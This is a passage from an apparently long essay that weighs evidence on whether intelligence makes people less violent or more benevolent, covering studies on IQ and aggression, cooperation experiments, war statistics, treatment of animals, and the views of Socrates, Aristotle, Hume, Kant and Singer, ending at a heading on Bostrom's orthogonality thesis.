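A 2026 review by Ángel Romero-Martínez and colleagues combined results from 131 studies. Dolan (2026), in *People who engage in impulsive violence tend to have lower IQ scores*, reports that 1,860 violent people scored lower on average than 3,888 non-violent people on both verbal and non-verbal tests. Across a larger pool of 33,118 people, the correlations between intelligence and aggression ranged from −0.09 to −0.20. Squaring these correlations shows that the two measures share about 1 to 4% of their variation. A link of this size shows up clearly in a large group but is far too weak to predict what a particular person will do.

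The link was mainly with reactive aggression. Romero-Martínez thinks people with weaker verbal and problem-solving skills have fewer ways to deal with frustration or settle an argument, which makes an outburst more likely. This explanation doesn't apply to calm, planned killings.

Urruela, Pérez-Reigosa and colleagues (2025), in *Remarkable Differential Verbal and Non-Verbal/Performance Cognitive Profiles in Homicide and Sexual Offenders*, note that prisoners score lower on cognitive tests, on average, than the general population, but prisons hold only offenders the police have caught.

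Genetic studies help show what came first, because a person's genes are fixed before he can miss school or go to prison. Researchers add up many small genetic differences into a polygenic score, which very roughly predicts how far someone will go in education. According to PsyPost, Wertz et al. found that these scores also weakly predict criminal offending, though most people never get a criminal record whatever their score. A 2024 study of people with drug and alcohol problems, *Disentangling heterogeneity in substance use disorder*, also found fewer criminal records among those with higher scores for education.

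These scores don't isolate intelligence. The genes that help people stay in school also affect self-control, and parents who pass on such genes may also provide a calmer home. The genetic evidence makes it less likely that crime and its consequences are the whole reason for low test scores, but it doesn't show whether intelligence or self-control keeps people from committing crimes.

### Cooperation in experiments

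Experiments can show whether more intelligent people cooperate more when they could gain by cheating. Most use the prisoner's dilemma, the game that the two raiding bands faced in the previous section. Do more intelligent players sustain cooperation better when the game is repeated?

Jones (2008), in *Are smarter groups more cooperative?*, compared repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments run at American colleges between 1959 and 2003. Students cooperated 5 to 8% more often for every 100 points on their college's average SAT admissions test score. But selective colleges also have richer students, who may know and trust each other more.

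Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2018), in *Higher Intelligence Groups Have Higher Cooperation Rates in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, avoided much of this problem by sorting otherwise similar people into groups with higher and lower intelligence scores. Both kinds of group cooperated about equally at first, but cooperation then rose to almost 100% in the higher-scoring groups and declined in the others. When they made each game likely to end sooner, the difference disappeared.

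So the more intelligent players didn't start out nicer. They learned that cooperation paid, and they cooperated more only where it did.

#### When the players will not meet again

*Individual Characteristics vs. Experience* (Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2017) describes a Spanish experiment that separated reasoning from generosity. Students took an abstract reasoning test and said how much of €10 they would give to an anonymous stranger. The researchers used the results to sort 162 students into four groups, one for each combination of high or low reasoning and high or low generosity. Each student then played only against others from the same group, without knowing how the groups had been formed.

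In the first stage, students played ten single games against changing partners. If both cooperated, each could earn €20, and if both cheated, each could earn €10. A student who cheated a cooperative partner could earn €28 and leave the partner with nothing. Students who reasoned better cooperated less in these games. Those with high scores for both reasoning and generosity cooperated no more than those with low scores for both, so their reasoning may have offset their generosity.

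The students then played three games of ten rounds, each against a single partner. Better reasoners cooperated more in the first game, but not in the second or third, because by then the others had learned to cooperate as much.

Among students who knew that a game had exactly ten rounds, about 40 to 60% cooperated until the last one, when cooperation collapsed. Better reasoning didn't make it collapse sooner, although in theory the students should have cheated from the start, for the reason given in the previous section.

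When students expected their partner to cheat, they cooperated in fewer than 3% of decisions in the single games and fewer than 6% in the longer ones. The better reasoners also gave slightly less to the stranger at the beginning (a correlation of −0.17). Reasoning helped these students see when cooperation was worthwhile, but there is no sign that it made them care more about their partners.

#### Other results

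Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues report mixed results from other experiments. In one with 1,000 trainee truck drivers, people with higher IQs predicted others' choices better and adjusted their own choices more to what the other player had done. In another, intelligence didn't predict whether an individual would cooperate over ten rounds, but pairs with a higher average intelligence score cooperated more. In a third, people who consistently maximised their own earnings had higher IQs.

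Knowing a partner's ability can also reduce cooperation. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues told players each other's intelligence scores, and cooperation fell. Higher scorers trusted lower-scoring partners less. In another game, where both players gained by coordinating but each preferred a different outcome, the higher scorers tried to force the outcome they preferred.

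This is a problem for the restraint view, because intelligent people's cooperation with each other may not extend to those they consider less able. But a cheat in these games can only cost his partner a few euros, not injure or kill him, so the experiments are better evidence about trade and promises than about violence.

### Generosity to strangers

Someone who doesn't cheat a partner who can retaliate is showing restraint, but benevolence requires more. One way to study benevolence is to look at people who give a lot to strangers.

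*Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2026) compared 119 effective altruists, 65 people who had given a kidney to a stranger, and 176 members of the public. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence to work out how to do the most good, mainly through donations. The effective altruists said they gave away an average of 15.6% of their income, the kidney donors 10.5% and the public 3.7%.

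The effective altruists did better than the public on reasoning problems, but worse at recognising emotions in written statements. The organ donors had more empathy than the public. They scored lower on a short test of resisting a tempting wrong answer, but higher on a longer set of reasoning problems. People can evidently be extremely generous to strangers without being unusually good at reasoning.

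The researchers then tested whether empathy and reasoning each predicted generosity when the other was held constant. Among the effective altruists and the organ donors, both traits predicted giving more to effective charities in an experiment. Among the public, empathy was generally the better predictor, and more empathetic people donated a larger share of their income in real life.

When the analysis allowed the effects of empathy and reasoning to depend on each other, better reasoners reported donating a smaller share of their income, among both the effective altruists and the public. Empathy had no significant negative effect on any measure of generosity. Law and colleagues suggest that reasoning may make people more aware of other uses for the money, or may guide where they give more than it guides how much they give.

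Among the public, better reasoners cared more about whether their help was effective, but only if they also had a lot of empathy. Among people with little empathy, better reasoners cared less about effectiveness. We would expect this if reasoning helps people pursue what they already care about.

The study can't show what makes people generous, because it measured everything at about the same time. The effective altruists also came from a movement that values reasoning, so their high scores may reflect who joins the movement more than who is kind. Three of the four parts of the reasoning measure were questionnaires, on things such as how much people enjoy hard thinking, so it is not an intelligence test.

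Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Mindfulness may be associated with less prosocial engagement among high intelligence individuals*, gave 759 Chinese students an intelligence test made up of visual puzzles. Students with higher scores tended to describe themselves as more helpful, with a correlation of 0.29. Empathy accounted for a little over a quarter of the link. However, people are poor judges of their own kindness, so these self-ratings may be inaccurate.

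The link reversed among the students who scored highest for mindfulness, meaning attention to the present moment. The evidence for this reversal is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper gives the probability of seeing such a reversal by chance as less than 0.001, but its test statistic, −2.20, corresponds to a probability of about 0.03.

### Psychopathy

Psychopathy is a personality pattern that combines a lack of empathy and remorse with manipulative, impulsive and antisocial behaviour. If intelligence reliably made people care about others, psychopaths should be much less intelligent than average, yet they are popularly imagined as brilliant.

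The image of the clever psychopath goes back at least to the psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley, who proposed the first formal criteria for psychopathy and thought psychopaths were usually cleverer than average. Later research hasn't supported him. *Psychopathy, intelligence and emotional responding in a non-forensic sample* describes the link between intelligence and scores on the standard psychopathy checklist as generally weak, though different psychopathic traits may relate to intelligence in different ways. *Facets of Psychopathy, Intelligence, and Aggressive Antisocial Behaviors in Young Violent Offenders* concludes that intelligence isn't necessarily relevant to understanding psychopathic or aggressive behaviour in these offenders.

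Psychopathy is only weakly linked to intelligence. Psychopaths aren't especially clever, but a lack of empathy doesn't require low intelligence either. An intelligent psychopath may understand very well what his victim feels and not care. If such people also plan better, intelligence could make them more dangerous, and Frisell and colleagues mention clinical studies that point this way. They doubt that this affects the general pattern much, since the Swedish data show less violence at higher intelligence scores.

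### Educated killers

Nearly all of this evidence concerns people who broke the law, usually alone and often in anger. Governments have killed far more people through organisations staffed partly by able and well-educated men.

The Einsatzgruppen were mobile killing units that followed the German army into the Soviet Union in 1941 and shot Jews, Roma, communist officials and others. Among the commanders of the four units, Otto Rasch had two doctorates, Franz Walter Stahlecker had a doctorate in law, and Otto Ohlendorf had studied law and economics. Ohlendorf testified at Nuremberg that his unit killed about 90,000 men, women and children in the year he led it. That is more than four-fifths of the number of murders InSight Crime counted in all of Latin America and the Caribbean in 2025.

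Ohlendorf also explained that he had organised the shootings so that several men fired at the same time and none of them would feel personally responsible. This is a clear case of what Roscoe describes, a person using his intelligence to get around an aversion to killing, in this case his men's.

Education is only an indirect measure of intelligence, but some of the men who ranked above these commanders took IQ tests. Gustave Gilbert, an American psychologist at the Nuremberg prison, tested 21 of the leading defendants. Their IQs ranged from 106 to 143, with an average of 128. The banker Hjalmar Schacht, whom the court acquitted, scored highest.

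These cases refute the claim that intelligence prevents people from doing terrible things. They don't show that it makes people more willing to do them, because governments choose able people for senior posts of every kind. Suppose that 2% of ordinary men would agree to command a killing unit, but only 1% of highly educated men. A country with 100,000 highly educated men would still have 1,000 willing candidates, and it would need only a few dozen. Its commanders could all have doctorates even though education had halved the share of men willing to serve.

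So the evidence on Swedish conscripts and the evidence on Einsatzgruppen commanders don't contradict each other. People with high test scores are less likely to hit someone in a rage or rob a shop, perhaps because they have more self-control or more to lose. A man who kills on his government's orders doesn't need a bad temper, and he may expect a promotion instead of a prison sentence. His intelligence also makes him more useful to the organisation.

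Crime records can't show how intelligence affects killing on a government's orders, because courts rarely treat it as a crime while that government is in power. A related problem, raised by a reader of Stewart-Williams, is that ability affects who becomes a soldier or police officer, since people with good alternatives may choose other careers. A better test would compare the intelligence test scores of people who obeyed an order to kill civilians with those of people in the same unit who refused.

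## Harms that homicide rates leave out

A killing rate would include the 90,000 people Ohlendorf's unit shot. If his government had instead kept the same people in camps for years, beaten them and let them live, the rate would not have included them. The rate doesn't measure how much the victims suffered, what the killers wanted or what happened to the survivors, so it is a poor guide to cruelty.

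### Suffering without death

Homicide rates don't count people who are enslaved. The International Labour Organization and its partners estimated that 49.6 million people were living in modern slavery in 2021, or roughly 630 of every 100,000 people. About 28 million were in forced labour and 22 million in forced marriages. The figure isn't directly comparable with a homicide rate, because it counts everyone enslaved at one time, while a homicide rate counts new victims each year. In the transatlantic slave trade, about 12.5 million Africans were forced onto ships, and nearly two million died on the way. A count of deaths might include those two million, but it would leave out the enslavement of those who survived.

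Chimpanzees have nothing like slavery. A slave owner has to stop people from running away, tell them what to do and keep or sell what they produce. That takes guards or chains, language, and usually a law that makes strangers return runaways. The closest chimpanzee behaviour is a male bullying a female into following him away from the others, sometimes for weeks, but he has to watch her himself.

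Prisons also need tools and organisation. They hold more than 11 million people worldwide, about 140 of every 100,000. Prisons keep some killers away from new victims, so not all of this imprisonment is cruelty, but a killing rate doesn't show whether a prison is decent or brutal. Torture often depends on language, because an interrogator wants answers and a ruler who tortures to frighten his subjects needs them to hear about it. Governments hide torture, so there is no reliable worldwide figure.

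Humans are worse than chimpanzees for harms that take organisation, but chimpanzees are probably worse for everyday violence, which takes none. Male chimpanzees often beat females, and the 2006 survey suggested that chimpanzees attack each other far more often than people do. Violence at home is common among humans too. The World Health Organization estimated in 2025 that a partner had physically or sexually attacked 316 million women in the past year, or 11% of women aged 15 and over.

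### Can chimpanzees be cruel?

Chimpanzee attacks are brutal. Mitani told Prothom Alo that the Ngogo attackers beat and jump on their victims relentlessly. The bites leave cuts, but he thinks adults usually die of internal injuries. In some attacks elsewhere, chimpanzees have torn off a male's testicles. *Intercommunity interactions and killings in central chimpanzees* describes a male at Loango biting into a dead infant's leg, tearing off flesh and chewing it.

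None of this proves that the attackers want their victims to suffer. A dead infant feels nothing, and a long beating may only mean that an adult is hard to kill without weapons. Mitani says a single chimpanzee can kill an infant quickly, with a few bites or by slamming it to the ground. The stalking that Wrangham describes is good evidence that raiders intend to attack, but they would stalk a rival even if they only wanted to remove it.

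To intend suffering, an attacker must understand that the victim can suffer and want the victim to suffer. Chimpanzees may partly understand that others can suffer, since they often put an arm around the loser of a fight. In 2007, Keith Jensen, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello tested whether captive chimpanzees would harm each other out of spite. A chimpanzee could pull a rope to collapse a table and deprive another of food. Chimpanzees often did this when the other had stolen the food from them, but were not especially likely to when a person had taken their food and given it to the other. They seemed to want revenge on a thief but not to enjoy another's loss for its own sake. Losing a meal is very different from being beaten, though, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about attacks.

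Chimpanzees clearly intend to injure, but there is no good evidence that they intend to make their victims suffer. Cruelty, as defined here, also includes indifference to suffering. A chimpanzee that comforts a friend and ignores an enemy's screams may meet that definition, if it understands that the enemy is in pain. Human torture is a clearer case, because a torturer chooses a method for the pain he knows it will cause. This kind of cruelty probably requires a good understanding of other minds.

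### When a few wars do most of the killing

Killing rates can also be a misleading measure of deaths, because a few enormous wars cause most war deaths. Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) note in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* that the median war between states since 1823 caused 7,900 battle deaths, while the Second World War caused 16.6 million, about 2,100 times as many.

Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme cases are rare but common enough to have a large effect on the average. Human height is not heavy-tailed, but Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, imagines that it is, with Americans' average height unchanged. About 180 million Americans would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone who measured a few thousand of these people would probably get the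 average badly wrong.

The same thing can happen with wars. Suppose one war starts every year, with a 99% chance of killing 10,000 people and a 1% chance of killing 20 million. The long-run average is

(0.99 × 10,000) + (0.01 × 20,000,000) = 209,900 deaths a year

The huge wars cause 95% of those deaths, but there is a 61% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of going 50 years without one. Someone who measured the average over such a period would get 10,000, one twenty-first of the true average.

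Clauset finds that a power law fits the death tolls of larger wars well. He estimates that the chance that such a war kills at least *x* soldiers is proportional to *x*^−0.53. Wars that kill at least 10*x* soldiers are therefore only about 3.4 times as rare as wars that kill at least *x*.

Clauset and colleagues studied how annual battle deaths changed during wars between 1946 and 2008. In civil wars, a tenfold or even hundredfold rise from one year to the next was about as likely as an equally large fall. Wars between states seemed to follow the same pattern, although there were far fewer of them. Very large civil wars tended to become less intense, but wars between states showed a continuing risk of escalation. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller thinks leaders escalate because they don't want to lose. In the Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019), he says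 each decision may look reasonable at the time, but together they can lead to a catastrophe nobody intended. Foresight about the next step is evidently not enough to prevent this.

### Has war declined?

Pinker argues that war has become less common and less deadly since 1945, especially between great powers and between rich countries. Historians call this period the Long Peace. His critics mostly accept that fewer people have died in battle, but they doubt that the underlying risk of war has changed.

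Cirillo and Taleb (*On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, 2015) collected 565 conflicts from the past 2,000 years, each with more than 3,000 deaths. Those that killed at least five million people came 93 years apart on average. If such wars start at random, there is a 52% chance of going 60 years without one. When they scaled past death tolls to today's population, the average gap fell to 35 years, which lowers that chance to 18%. Neither chance is low enough for a 60-year gap to show that the danger has fallen.

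Clauset tested the Long Peace more directly, using 95 wars between states. He called a war large if it caused at least 26,625 battle deaths. Nineteen large wars began between 1823 and 1939, about one every six years, but only five between 1940 and 2003, about one every 13 years. He kept each war's start date but repeatedly gave it a size drawn at random from the record. About 62% of these simulated histories contained a peace at least as long as the real one, with no more large wars. He calculated that the Long Peace would have to last about another century before chance became an unlikely explanation.

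Braumoeller found no long-term decline in war either. He told 80,000 Hours that he had wanted Pinker to be right, but that he tested three meanings of "decline of war" and found a fall in only one, and only at the end of the Cold War. He also says that Pinker used the only graph, out of six in an unpublished paper, that showed a decline. He thinks peace depends less on human progress than on international orders, such as the Western alliance, which reduce war among their members but can make war with outsiders more likely. He adds that Enlightenment thought produced new reasons to fight, including nationalism and revolution.

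#### The reply to the critics

In *Fooled by Belligerence*, a reply to an essay by Taleb, Pinker says he never claimed that a catastrophic war had become impossible. War may now be less likely even though the worst possible war would be deadlier. He also argues that death-toll statistics leave out relevant evidence, such as the fact that rich countries have stopped planning wars against each other and that conquest had almost disappeared when he wrote. His stronger point is that other kinds of cruelty, such as slave auctions and torture-executions, don't follow the statistics of war, and nobody expects them to return suddenly by chance.

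The economist Michael Spagat complains in a review of Braumoeller's book that it attacks a theory of steady progress that Pinker doesn't hold. *After the Hemoclysm*, which Spagat wrote with Fagan and Van Weezel, makes a better statistical case for a decline. The three point out that the data Clauset and Braumoeller used include early wars only if Britain or France recognised both sides as states. The data therefore contain no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913, which makes the nineteenth century look more peaceful than it was. Spagat and his colleagues used a newer list of 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011 and found that new wars became much less frequent after 1950. They think the superpowers learned from the Korean War to keep their wars limited.

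The choice of data doesn't explain the whole disagreement. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) also analyses 95 wars between states and finds that 1950 is the most likely date of a change, though 1939 and 1965 are plausible too. Better military medicine is another difficulty, because it has turned many deaths into injuries. Spagat and colleagues accept this but count the saved lives as part of the decline, which makes sense only if the question is the risk of dying.

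Recent years have weakened Pinker's case. In 2022 he told the Financial Times that the invasion of Ukraine "changed the data", and that he had thought conquest had died out, as human sacrifice had. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) reports eight conflicts between states in 2025, the most since its records began in 1946. Organised violence killed about 244,600 people that year, or 3 per 100,000. At least 94,700 of them died in the war between Russia and Ukraine, and that year of fighting alone would easily pass Clauset's threshold for a large war.

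There is decent evidence that conventional wars became less frequent after 1950, at least until 2011. The evidence that another world war has become less likely is much weaker, and the risk of a world war matters more for the long-run death rate.

### What nuclear weapons add

Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces* that nine countries had 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles, roughly 130 more than a year earlier. These weapons may have helped prevent war between the great powers by making it suicidal. They also make it possible to kill far more people than in any past war, so they could lower the death rate for decades and then raise it enormously.

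The risk of a war with a billion battle deaths could add about 6 deaths a year per 100,000 of today's population to the human side of the comparison with chimpanzees. Nautilus' *Why our postwar long peace is fragile* reports Clauset's estimate of the time until such a war if the historical pattern continued. The median was 1,339 years, with a 5% chance of less than 400 and a 5% chance of more than 11,000. If the risk is the same every year, that median means an annual risk of about 0.05%. Multiplying that by a billion deaths gives an average of about 520,000 a year.

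Adding 6 to the recent rate of 8 for all violence gives 14, still only about a tenth of the chimpanzee rate of 146. The total would reach 146 only if the annual risk of a war that killed a billion people were about 1.1%, more than 20 times Clauset's estimate. Few wars in his data involved a country with nuclear weapons, so his estimate may be far too low or too high. The modern human rate is low only if the risk of such a war is also low.

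Chimpanzees can't cause a disaster on this scale, even in an outbreak like the one at Ngogo.

### Victims of other species

Comparing killings within a species leaves out most of the animals that people kill. According to the UN Food and Agriculture Organization, people slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, about nine in ten of them chickens. At any one time, farmers keep more than 25 billion chickens, about 1.5 billion cattle and nearly a billion pigs. Alison Mood and Phil Brooke estimate that people also catch between 1.1 and 2.2 trillion wild fish a year, many of which become feed for other animals.

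Chimpanzees kill other species too. The primatologist Craig Stanford estimated that a community of about 45 at Gombe killed up to 150 animals in some years, mostly red colobus monkeys. That is about three a year per chimpanzee, while people kill about ten land animals a year per person. At Ngogo, the number of red colobus fell by almost 90% between the mid-1970s and 2007, and hunting by chimpanzees seems to have been the main cause.

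Chimpanzees also attack gorillas. *Lethal coalitionary attacks of chimpanzees* reports nine peaceful meetings between the two species at Loango from 2014 to 2018, including two in which they fed in the same trees. In 2019, parties of 27 chimpanzees twice attacked smaller groups of gorillas, and both attacks caused deaths.

The difference between people and chimpanzees is therefore smaller than it seems from the total of 80 billion, at least if we leave out fish. But a count of deaths doesn't measure how the animals live or die. Most farmed chickens spend their whole lives in crowded sheds, while a monkey lives freely until the hunt. The monkey's death may be worse, though, since chimpanzees sometimes start eating before their prey is dead.

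People have also driven at least 680 vertebrate species to extinction since the sixteenth century, according to a 2019 report by IPBES, the United Nations' biodiversity panel. Extinction is a different kind of harm from cruelty, because a species can die out when its members fail to breed, even if none of them dies in pain.

#### Whether animals belong in the count

The argument for counting harm to animals is that pain is bad for whoever feels it. Singer (2015), in *The Logic of Effective Altruism*, writes that superior human intelligence was bad for chimpanzees and good for humans. He considers it debatable whether it was good overall, which depends partly on whether the value of human life makes up for the suffering people have caused animals.

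One objection to counting animals killed for food is that eating meat is different from murder. Most people who buy a chicken don't want it to have suffered, and many would pay a little more if it had not. If every animal killed for food counted as a victim of cruelty, lions would be among the cruellest creatures on earth. The original comparison was also about how animals treat their own kind, and counting the killing of other species could make almost any predator look worse than a chimpanzee.

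This is a good reason to keep animals out of the violent death rate, but a poor reason to ignore them when judging Hall's claim that smarter creatures are better. Unlike lions, many people can understand what the animals they eat feel, and can live on plants instead. Being indifferent to an animal's pain is less wicked than enjoying it, but the difference doesn't matter to the animal, and indifference on a modern farm can cause far more suffering than any sadist could.

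### What intelligence has done for others

Intelligence also lets people help on a scale that no chimpanzee could. Smallpox killed around 300 million people in the twentieth century before vaccination wiped it out. A 2024 study led by the World Health Organization estimated that vaccines had saved 154 million lives in 50 years, or about three million a year. Violence, at 8 deaths per 100,000 people, kills roughly 600,000 a year, about a fifth as many as vaccines save.

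The lives saved don't cancel out the killings, just as a surgeon who has saved five patients still may not murder another. Saving lives isn't always evidence of kindness either, since companies sell vaccines for profit and governments want healthy workers. Foreign relief is better evidence, because many donors will never meet the people they help. Chimpanzees sometimes adopt orphans or share food, but mostly within their own community.

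Laws that protect animals are even better evidence, because animals can't repay the people who protect them. Britain made it a crime to treat cattle cruelly in 1822, and the European Union banned barren battery cages for laying hens in 2012. No other species is known to limit how it treats its prey. But these laws often don't apply where compliance would be most expensive. The main American law on humane slaughter, for instance, doesn't cover chickens.

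### How the verdict depends on the measure

| Measure | Which species does worse |
|---|---|
| Violent death rate, foragers and chimpanzees | Too close to tell |
| Violent death rate, the world in 2004–2021 and chimpanzees | Chimpanzees, by about 18 times |
| Physical attacks that don't kill | Chimpanzees, probably by a wide margin |
| Slavery, imprisonment and torture | Humans |
| The worst conflict the species could cause | Humans, by far |
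| Land animals killed for food, per head | Humans, by about three times |
| Help for strangers | Chimpanzees, who give very little |

Humans behave worst toward victims who can't fight back, such as slaves, prisoners and farm animals. But abolition and animal protection laws suggest that fear of retaliation isn't the only thing that restrains humans.

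## Whether understanding what is right makes a mind good

Many people who campaigned to free slaves or protect animals believed they had seen a wrong that others had missed. If seeing a wrong were enough to stop someone doing it, a mind that fully understood right and wrong would be good, whatever its species. Philosophers have argued about this claim for more than two thousand years. Killing rates can't settle it, because they show what usually happens among apes and people, and the claim is about what must be true of any mind.

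### Does anyone do wrong knowingly?

In Plato's *Protagoras*, a dialogue from the fourth century BC, Socrates argues that nobody acts against what they know is best. He says most people think anger, pleasure, love or fear can drag knowledge about like a slave. Socrates thinks it is absurd to say that a man knows he should stop drinking but is overcome by pleasure.

1. Pleasure is the only good and pain the only evil. People call some pleasures bad, but only because illness or poverty follows, and they call surgery good only because it brings health.
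2. So "he did something bad because pleasure overcame him" means "he did something bad because something good overcame him".
3. The good must have been smaller than the bad, or his choice would not have been a mistake.
4. Nobody freely chooses what he knows to be the worse option.
5. So the man misjudged the amounts, and what people call being overcome by pleasure is really ignorance.

Socrates compares the mistake to an error of eyesight, since things look larger when they are near. Suppose an evening's drinking brings a man 10 units of pleasure and 15 units of pain the next day. If tomorrow's pain looks half its real size, it seems like only 7.5 units, so he drinks. An "art of measurement" that corrects for distance would save him. Socrates would say much the same of a band that raids its neighbours because it gives too little weight to next year.

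The first step is doubtful, and Socrates tells his listeners that they can still take it back if they can name a good other than pleasure. A man who values both pleasure and loyalty can betray a friend for pleasure while knowing exactly what he is giving up, and it is not absurd to say so. The fourth step is also doubtful, because it assumes that people always choose what they think best, which most people deny.

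Even if the argument works, it concerns only the chooser's own pleasure and pain. It might restrain the drinker, but it wouldn't stop a raider who has correctly judged that an ambush will bring him land at no risk. Socrates would also have to show that wronging others always brings the wrongdoer more pain than pleasure. Near the end of the dialogue, Plato has the speakers agree that honourable actions, such as going to war, are also good and pleasant, but this is hard to believe in the case of a soldier who dies in agony at twenty.

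#### Aristotle on weakness of will

In Book VII of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle objects that Socrates' view plainly contradicts what we observe. A man who gives in to temptation doesn't think, before it arrives, that he ought to give in.

To explain why people do what they know is wrong, Aristotle separates two senses of "know". A man can have knowledge without using it, as when he is asleep, mad or drunk, and strong passions put people in a similar state. A man in a rage can say "I shouldn't be doing this" in much the same way that a drunk can recite the verses of the philosopher Empedocles without understanding them. A man may also hold a general rule against eating sweet things, but believe that sweet things are pleasant and that the food in front of him is sweet. When he is hungry for it, the thought of pleasure is the active one, and he eats.

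Aristotle admits that this account agrees with much of what Socrates said, because passion doesn't overcome knowledge that is fully in use. But it implies a different remedy, since someone who can't use what he knows when he is angry needs self-control more than further knowledge. The link between low test scores and violence fits this fairly well, because it mainly involves reactive aggression.

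Aristotle also describes a self-indulgent man who pursues every pleasure because he thinks he should. He feels no conflict or regret. Otto Ohlendorf, who calmly organised mass shootings, resembles this man more than the drunk. Socrates would say that such a person has a false belief about what is good. Or he may have made no mistake and simply not care about his victims.

### Hume's faultless reasoner

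David Hume argues in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), that reason alone never moves anyone to act. Reasoning can discover how ideas are related, as in mathematics, or what causes what. A merchant adds up his accounts, but the total affects what he does only because he wants to pay his debts and buy goods. A person could reason perfectly and still be indifferent to every possible result, in which case knowing how to bring the results about would not move him.

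Hume wrote that it would not be contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger. Suppose a man can save everyone on a distant continent by pressing a button with a sharp edge. He knows how many people will die if he doesn't press it and how much they will suffer. He has read every book on ethics and can explain why most of them imply that he should press it. He doesn't press it, because he would rather not be scratched.

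Hume says it is not contrary to reason for a man to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger. We can call such a man a monster, but it is hard to find a mistake in his reasoning. He already knows any fact we could mention, he has no false beliefs, and his plan for avoiding the scratch will work. This is what Hume means when he calls reason the "slave of the passions". Socrates' opponents gave knowledge the same position, and Hume thinks reason belongs there.

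Hume's view still allows reasoning to prevent a lot of violence. He accepts that a desire is unreasonable if it rests on a false belief or leads someone to choose means that won't work. So he could agree with Pinker that a mob may calm down when it learns that a minority hasn't poisoned the wells. But a ruler who wants the minority's land has no such reason to change his mind.

He also explains why reason seems to do more than this. Some passions, including benevolence and kindness to children, can be so calm that people mistake them for reasoning. A person who works out which charity saves the most lives may seem to be moved by reason alone, when they are using reason to pursue an aim that came from a calm kindness. This fits the earlier finding that better reasoners among the public cared more about helping effectively only if they also had a lot of empathy.

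#### Has he missed a fact?

Hume's conclusion depends on his narrow account of reason as the discovery of truths about ideas, causes and effects. Someone could reply that there are also truths about what we have reason to do. One of them might be that the suffering of a continent is a reason to put up with a scratch. On this view, the man at the button has missed the fact that matters most to his choice.

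In *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a later section of the *Treatise*, Hume argues that knowing what is virtuous doesn't by itself make the will conform to it. To show that moral truths bind every rational mind, he says, one must prove that grasping them would move every well-disposed mind, however different from ours. Hume doesn't think anyone can prove this in advance, because we learn what causes what only from experience.

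This is a good reason to doubt that moral knowledge *must* move every mind, though it doesn't prove that no such knowledge could exist. It also limits what we can learn from evidence about humans, because nearly all our experience of moral judgement comes from one species.

### Kant's law for all rational beings

Immanuel Kant thought that morality comes from reason, not from feelings. In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he argues roughly as follows.

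1. A moral law, such as the law against lying, holds for every rational being and not only for humans, so it can't rest on human feelings.
2. A rational being with a will has to think of itself as free when it acts, taking its principles from its own reason instead of from outside impulses.
3. A free will still follows a law, but one it gives itself. No particular desire can dictate that law, so all that remains is the rule to act only on principles that could be laws for everyone.
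4. So a free will and a will under moral laws are the same thing.

A man who borrows money on a promise to repay it that he doesn't intend to keep breaks this rule. If everyone made such promises when they needed money, nobody would believe them, so his principle couldn't work as a law for everyone.

The third step relies on a sense of "free" that intelligence doesn't guarantee. A warlord might adopt the principle of doing whatever gets him more land, and follow it all his life without taking orders from anyone. Kant would answer that the warlord's will isn't free in the full sense, because his desire for land determines his principle. But a mind can be excellent at planning without being free in that sense, so we can't infer from its cleverness that it is moral.

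Kant writes that understanding and wit can become extremely harmful if the will behind them isn't good, and that a villain's coolness makes him more dangerous. He considers the instructions a doctor follows to cure a patient and those a poisoner follows to kill one equally good as means to their ends. In his view, people often know what reason commands and don't do it, and only a perfectly good will, such as God's, would always do it.

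Kant is more hopeful about what bad people want. He thinks even the worst scoundrel, if he is used to reasoning, wishes he were better when shown examples of honesty and kindness, but can't manage it because of his other desires. Kant offers no evidence for this, and it seems doubtful for a psychopath who feels no remorse. He is also sure that a pure thought can move someone to act, which is the connection Hume wanted someone to prove, but he admits that human reason can't explain how.

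Kant and Hume disagree about whether the man at the button violates a law of reason, but much less about whether such a man could exist.

### Singer on impartial reason

Peter Singer argues in *The Expanding Circle* (1981) that altruism began as an evolved concern for relatives and members of one's own group, and that reasoning then extended this existing concern to others. People who live together have to justify their conduct to each other, and "because I'm the one who benefits" won't persuade anybody else, so they have to offer reasons that an outsider could accept. Once people think this way, it is hard to justify limiting their concern to their own group. Singer concludes that an ethical decision must give equal weight to the interests of everyone it affects.

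Peter Singer told the physicist Sean Carroll, in an interview on Carroll's website Preposterous Universe, that he had first relied on a rule about moral language. Under this rule, a moral judgement can't permit Singer to treat Carroll a certain way just because he is Singer. He came to think this wasn't enough, because the rule only described how moral words are used. He then took from the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick the idea that people can look at things from "the point of view of the universe", which is broader than their own.

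Pinker's account of how violence declined relies on a similar argument. The difficult step is from not making an exception for oneself to giving everyone equal weight. "All parents should put their own children first" makes no exception for anyone, but it doesn't require us to treat strangers' children as we treat our own. An egoist can likewise hold that everyone should look after himself, and Sidgwick never found a proof that egoists are irrational.

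A mind that gives everyone's suffering zero weight is also impartial, because it treats everyone equally. Singer's argument therefore applies only to a creature that already cares about someone and has to justify itself to others. Humans usually meet both conditions, so he may well be right about how human concern came to include slaves and animals. But his argument gives no reason to expect a mind that cares about nobody to start caring.

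### Bostrom's orthogonality thesis

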